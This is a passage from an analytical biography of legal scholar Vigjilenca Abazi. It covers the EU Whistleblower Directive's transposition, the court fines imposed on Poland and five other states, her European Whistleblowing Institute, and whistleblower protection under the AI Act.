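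On the other points, the directive is closer to what Abazi wanted. It does not adopt the "clear and convincing" standard, but the employer still has to explain its actions once the whistleblower has shown that they made a report and suffered harm. The directive also resolves much of her complaint about trade secrets. Because it treats motive as irrelevant, a whistleblower who meets its conditions does not have to prove that they meant to serve the public interest.

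Official secrets are the main exception. Abazi had argued in earlier research that sometimes only insiders can reveal what overseers do not know to ask for. Article 18 of the draft would have given insiders a protected way to do so, but it did not say how long they must wait for the independent body to act before going public. The European Union avoided the question by leaving the existing rules on classified information in place, so an official who discloses such information cannot use the directive to override those rules.

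### Abazi's verdict and her influence

Abazi welcomed the directive despite these limits. After Parliament's vote, Abazi (2020) wrote in *Whistleblowing in Europe* that the directive offered leading legal standards across the EU for the first time. She added that whistleblowing can be effective only where public institutions work properly and the press is free. A whistleblower with full legal protection may still achieve nothing by reporting corruption to a prosecutor who is also corrupt.

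Abazi asked in the title of a 2020 *Industrial Law Journal* article whether the directive was a "game changer". A year later, in the *Common Market Law Review* article *Whistleblowing In the European Union*, Abazi (2021) answered enthusiastically that it had turned a marginal issue into "a world leading example of empowering public voices". She argued that EU whistleblower law had become a field of its own. The European Court of Human Rights' judgments and older sector-specific EU rules support this view, because the directive builds on both. The choice of legal basis counts against it, since the Council's lawyers saw the directive as a way of enforcing many separate bodies of EU law.

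Her employer, King's College London, says that the model law laid the foundation for the directive. It did not supply the directive's legal basis, because the EU rejected the one the model law used and chose one closer to the combination that Parliament's lawyers had preferred. Similar provisions in the two texts are weak evidence for the claim, because both texts drew on the Council of Europe's 2014 recommendation on whistleblowers and the case law of the European Court of Human Rights and would have had much in common anyway.

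The better case for her influence is that she helped make an EU law seem possible. When Greens/EFA presented the draft, a Commission official surprised observers by appearing not to oppose it, as Agence Europe's *Is Commission changing position on whistle-blowers directive?* (2016) reported. But in July 2016 Commission vice-president Jyrki Katainen told Parliament that the Commission's lawyers were still looking for a solid legal basis, according to Agence Europe's *Commission seeks legal basis for whistle-blower protection* (2016). Doubts about the legal basis also led Parliament's legal affairs committee to drop a formal request for legislation and settle for an ordinary report. By May 2017 the Commission had moved on to asking whether to legislate and how widely. The draft probably contributed to this change, along with Parliament's lawyers and the Commission's own work.

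Abazi's explanations give more credit to others. In her 2021 article she says public participation in making the law had considerable influence, and in her earlier chapter she stresses the long campaign by civil society and sympathetic legislators. The Maastricht University interview includes the murders of two journalists, in Malta and Slovakia, in its account of how political pressure grew. Greens/EFA had good reason to promote its own model law, but its *Breakthrough for whistleblowers as EU institutions agree on new law* also thanked whistleblowers, campaign groups, trade unions and journalists when negotiators reached agreement.

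## Putting the law into practice, and the turn to AI

Member states had until 17 December 2021 to transpose the EU Whistleblower Directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. Abazi had spent four years arguing that the EU should protect whistleblowers, and after 2019 she worked increasingly with those who would have to use the new rules, including trade unions, public authorities, judges and lawyers.

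### Advisory work after 2019

One of her partners was Eurocadres, which represents professionals and managers in the European trade union movement. They worked together on a project about transposing the directive into national law. The directive sets minimum standards, so unions could press governments to go further at that stage.

Her short article *Truth distancing?* (2020), in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, presents whistleblowing as a remedy for censorship during COVID-19. The best-known case of that period was Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan who warned colleagues about a cluster of pneumonia patients at the end of 2019. Days later, police reprimanded him for spreading false information. The directive might not have helped a doctor in his position, because a warning about a new disease does not necessarily involve a breach of EU rules.

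Abazi has advised on cases and legislation in two countries outside the EU. The Government Accountability Project, a Washington non-profit that represents whistleblowers, had accepted her as a fellow. King's College London says that through this collaboration she advised on prominent cases about the First Amendment, the US constitution's guarantee of free speech, including proceedings against the Trump administration. It does not name the cases, so her part in them is hard to judge. The work fits her view that whistleblowing is an exercise of free expression.

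In Britain she was one of the experts advising the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Whistleblowing, an informal group of members from both houses of Parliament. According to King's, she helped draft a House of Lords bill sponsored by Susan Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer. Kramer has campaigned for an independent Office of the Whistleblower, which could act against employers itself, whereas British whistleblowers now mostly have to sue their employers in an employment tribunal.

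In October 2024 Abazi produced a guide to strategic litigation for the European Trade Union Confederation. Strategic litigation means bringing a case to change the law or its application for many people besides the claimant. A union might support one dismissed worker's case to get a ruling that binds a whole industry.

In a 2025 conference paper, *Moving Beyond the EU's Court-Centric Legal Opportunity Structure*, Abazi criticises the EU for treating litigation as the main way to enforce or contest its law. "Legal opportunity structure" means the conditions, such as costs and rules on who may sue, that determine whether people can use the law for their cause. She accepts that litigation has made the EU more accountable, but argues that it takes a long time to learn and is expensive to use. This shuts out many individuals and civil society organisations, and marginalised groups most of all.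 Litigation also limits the kinds of claim they can make.

She therefore wants more attention to mechanisms that operate before anyone goes to court, and uses the directive as her case study. An employee who reports a breach to an authority can set off an investigation without hiring a lawyer or showing that the breach harmed them personally.

This works better for exposing wrongdoing than for protecting the person who exposes it. If a hospital dismisses a nurse for reporting faulty equipment, the rule that the hospital must justify the dismissal helps her only once she is in court. Whistleblowing is also open only to people who learn something through their work. Someone who lives beside a polluted river usually has no inside information and may still need to sue. Abazi calls whistleblowing a complement to litigation, so the paper is compatible with her guide for unions. A union may need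 an insider's documents to win its test case.

### Commission v Poland

The European Commission sued six member states for failing to transpose the directive into national law. The Court of Justice decided the Polish case first, on 25 April 2024 (*Case C-147/23*). The Commission normally has to win one case to establish a breach of EU law and a second to obtain a fine, but Article 260(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows it to ask for a fine straight away when a state has not notified it of any law carrying out a directive.

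Poland argued that its existing law already met some of the directive's requirements. The judges replied that scattered provisions were not enough. The lack of clear and specific rules was itself a barrier to protecting whistleblowers, according to a summary of the case by the Court of Justice of the European Union. Poland also got no credit for cooperating with the Commission before the case, because it had missed its own deadline for passing a law.

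The judges imposed a lump sum of €7 million, plus €40,000 for each further day of delay. The Advocate General had proposed about €7.1 million and €34,000 a day, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *CJEU Advocate issues opinion on Polish transposition failure*. Marta Kozak-Maśnicka, a doctoral researcher at the University of Warsaw, predicted in the Monitor's *ECJ fines Poland for failing to implement EU Directive on Whistleblowing* that parliament would now adopt the pending bill quickly. The resulting act is dated 14 June, seven weeks after the judgment.

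King's, Abazi's employer, is so far the only source for the claim that the case cites her 2020 article in the *Industrial Law Journal*, and it does not say which document contains the citation. It is more likely to be in the Advocate General's opinion, since Advocates General often cite academic writing in footnotes and the Court's judgments almost never do. Even if the claim is right, the citation probably had little effect on the result, because her article is about what the directive contains, while the dispute was about whether Poland had passed a law at all and how the Commission calculates fines, including whether a state's population should count towards its ability to pay.

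The other five judgments followed in March 2025. Delano's *Luxembourg condemned for late transposition of whistleblowers directive* lists the fines:

| Member state | Lump sum | Daily penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | €34 million | None |
| Czech Republic | €2.3 million | None |
| Hungary | €1.75 million | None |
| Estonia | €500,000 | €1,500 |
| Luxembourg | €375,000 | None |

Estonia was the only one of the five that still had no law in place. With the Polish fine, the lump sums come to almost €46 million. The money goes to the EU, not to whistleblowers who had no protection in the meantime. The fast route to a fine applies only when a state fails to notify its laws, so it doesn't cover a government that passes a full set of rules and then neglects to enforce them.

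### The European Whistleblowing Institute

Abazi's response to this problem is the European Whistleblowing Institute (EWI). In *We are EWI*, the institute says it wants to establish a legal profession in this field in Europe. It expects demand because, by its account, every organisation with at least 50 employees must have a "whistleblower officer", which is the institute's own term. The directive requires companies of this size to set up an internal reporting channel and name an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. That person or department may also have other duties.

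The institute trains the national authorities that receive whistleblowers' reports, and has done so in Belgium and Luxembourg. It also runs a moot court for students, in which teams argue an invented case before judges, and gives an annual prize for a master's thesis. The moot court is named after the lawyer Anna Myers, and the prize after David Lewis, a professor who helped establish research on whistleblowing.

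Its first European Whistleblowing Conference took place in Brussels on 4 April 2025. The partners included the campaign group Transparency International; the Whistleblowing International Network, which links organisations that support whistleblowers; and the Network of European Integrity and Whistleblowing Authorities (NEIWA). Universities in Galway and Göttingen and the French business school EDHEC were also partners.

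The Obama Foundation credits the EWI with a larger role, saying that under Abazi's direction the institute worked with researchers, policymakers and civil society to create the directive and campaign for it. The EWI's website does not say when it was founded, so dates alone cannot settle whether this is true, but the other evidence is against it. When Maastricht University reported Abazi's presentation of the draft directive in 2016, it described her as one of the drafters of a Greens/EFA initiative and did not mention an institute. Transparency International's *From policy to practice* credits a coalition of civil society organisations with helping to get the directive adopted.

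The strongest evidence is Abazi's own June 2025 essay, in which she recalls belonging to "a small coalition of advocates and experts" in 2016. She praises Myers, Marie Terracol of Transparency International and Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project for the directive's adoption. She was writing as the institute's director, on its own website, and had good reason to mention any part it had played. The institute's activities also presuppose an existing directive. The foundation most likely attributed to the EWI what Abazi had done herself before the institute was founded.

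### Enforcement, lawyers and wellbeing

The same essay contains Abazi's clearest statement of what whistleblowing is for. She considers it an act of democratic courage because it gives the public information it needs to hold power to account. She calls this its "epistemic function", meaning that a disclosure can change what a society knows about itself. This function makes whistleblowing politically powerful and explains why existing law has trouble accommodating it. She complains that the law too often treats whistleblowing as a way for organisations to manage risk, or as a matter between employer and employee.

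The draft she co-wrote in 2016 had itself relied on the EU's power over working conditions, and so treated whistleblowing as an employment matter. Her later essay shows the limits of that choice, since a law built around employment can give a nurse her job back but does little to address whether anyone acted on her report.

Abazi also writes that in 2016 governments used arguments about the EU's powers to hide their political reluctance. This is probably true of some governments, but it is not entirely fair as a general account, because lawyers for Parliament and the Commission, who were not opposed in principle, also spent a long time looking for a sound legal basis.

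Abazi argues that rules without sanctions remain symbolic, and she thinks too many national systems "lack the bite needed to ensure compliance or prevent retaliation". She also says that judges, prosecutors and lawyers need training. From sessions she has led with them, she concludes that the legal profession is only beginning to understand the directive, and she fears that the directive will add procedural hurdles where it was meant to simplify protection. She adds that whistleblowers need help with isolation and damage to their reputations, which a legal remedy does not fix.

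The essay gives no figures for any of this, but two publications from 2026 can be used to check it. On 21 April, Transparency International, its Irish branch and two partners published a study of how well the directive works across member states. They found gaps in national rules on remedies and the burden of proof, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Transparency International Publishes Report on the Effectiveness of EU Whistleblower Protection* (2026). They also found that enforcement bodies are fragmented, lack resources, and struggle to prevent retaliation or impose meaningful sanctions. Independent advice is hard to get, and charities often provide it without adequate funding.

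The authorities themselves said much the same a month later in NEIWA's *Declaration on Strengthening the Effectiveness of Whistleblower Protection in the European Union* (2026), adopted in Bratislava on 22 May on behalf of 33 authorities in 22 countries. They described enforcement as uneven and asked for proportionate and dissuasive sanctions and early measures to protect whistleblowers during proceedings. They also warned that limited mandates, lack of resources and threats to their independence could deter people from reporting.

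The declaration also supports Abazi's other two points. The authorities want training for judges and legal professionals. More than six years after the directive's adoption, they were still asking the Commission to clarify basic matters such as the reversed burden of proof and the right to choose between internal and external reporting. They also want every member state to provide legal and psychological support. The directive requires states to make advice available but leaves psychological support optional.

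This is good evidence that enforcement is weak, though it comes from a fairly small circle. Transparency International, the Whistleblowing International Network and NEIWA all helped to organise Abazi's 2025 conference, and the authorities stand to gain from calls for larger budgets. But the authorities also handle the cases, and they were criticising a system they belong to. Neither publication can show how often employers get away with retaliation, because states do not collect comparable data, and both call for better figures.

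A new anti-corruption law that Abazi's essay does not discuss, Directive (EU) 2026/1021, extends whistleblower protection by requiring states to apply it to reports of bribery, misappropriation, trading in influence and related offences. NEIWA welcomed this and asked legislators to cover all serious wrongdoing and breaches of national law. This broader coverage would bring EU law close to the scope of the 2016 draft.

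### Whistleblowing about AI

The institute planned its second conference for Brussels on 20 October 2026. Its theme was "Whistleblowing in the AI Era", and the subtitle listed national security, the rule of law and public accountability. The Whistleblowing International Network's *European Whistleblowing Conference* lists the partners as the network itself, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, the Centre of European Law at King's, the University of Göttingen, NEIWA and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The organisers wanted regulators, lawyers, academics, whistleblowers and employees of AI companies to attend. No account of the proceedings, or of anything Abazi said there, seems to have appeared by early December.

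Her own record on AI is thin, apart from her teaching and research interest in algorithmic transparency, and so far AI features more in her institute's programme than in her scholarship. She appears to have published no developed argument about whistleblowing in AI companies. Maastricht University's *Empowering Public Voices*, an invitation she wrote for a Brussels workshop during her years there, mentions "global data and technology" as a setting for whistleblowing but not AI.

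The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models that many of them run on. Under Article 87, the EU Whistleblower Directive applies to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. The Act does not create a separate system of protection, so an engineer who reports her employer relies on the national law that implements the directive, with whatever weaknesses that law has.

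The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. It is open to people with a professional connection to the companies concerned, including employees, contractors and shareholders. They can write in any official EU language and remain anonymous, and the Commission says a secure inbox lets the office ask them further questions without learning who they are. According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether the case falls within its remit. It then has three months, or six in exceptional cases, from receipt to report what it has done.

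For the first eight months the channel offered confidentiality without general protection from retaliation, because Article 87 was not due to apply until 2 August 2026. In a small team, an employer may easily guess who wrote an anonymous report. Pingen notes that some whistleblowers already had protection if their reports also concerned product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, made a similar point about product safety in Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. His organisation was a partner in the conference, but Abazi does not seem to have taken a public position on the question.

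Whistleblower protection under Article 87 of the AI Act probably began on 2 August as planned. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027, according to CEPS's *Artificial intelligence conformity assessment in Ukraine*. Article 87 is a separate provision, so the postponement does not by itself delay the protection, but it does reduce what whistleblowers can usefully report. Until December 2027, a company that skips the checks the Act will require for a high-risk recruitment system is not breaking that part of the Act, so an employee who reveals the omission may have no infringement to report.

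The new rules protect whistleblowers least in national security, the first item in the conference's subtitle. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the directive does not change laws on official secrets. Article 87 therefore does not protect an engineer who discovers that a classified targeting system is unreliable, and she has to depend on whatever protection her own country offers.
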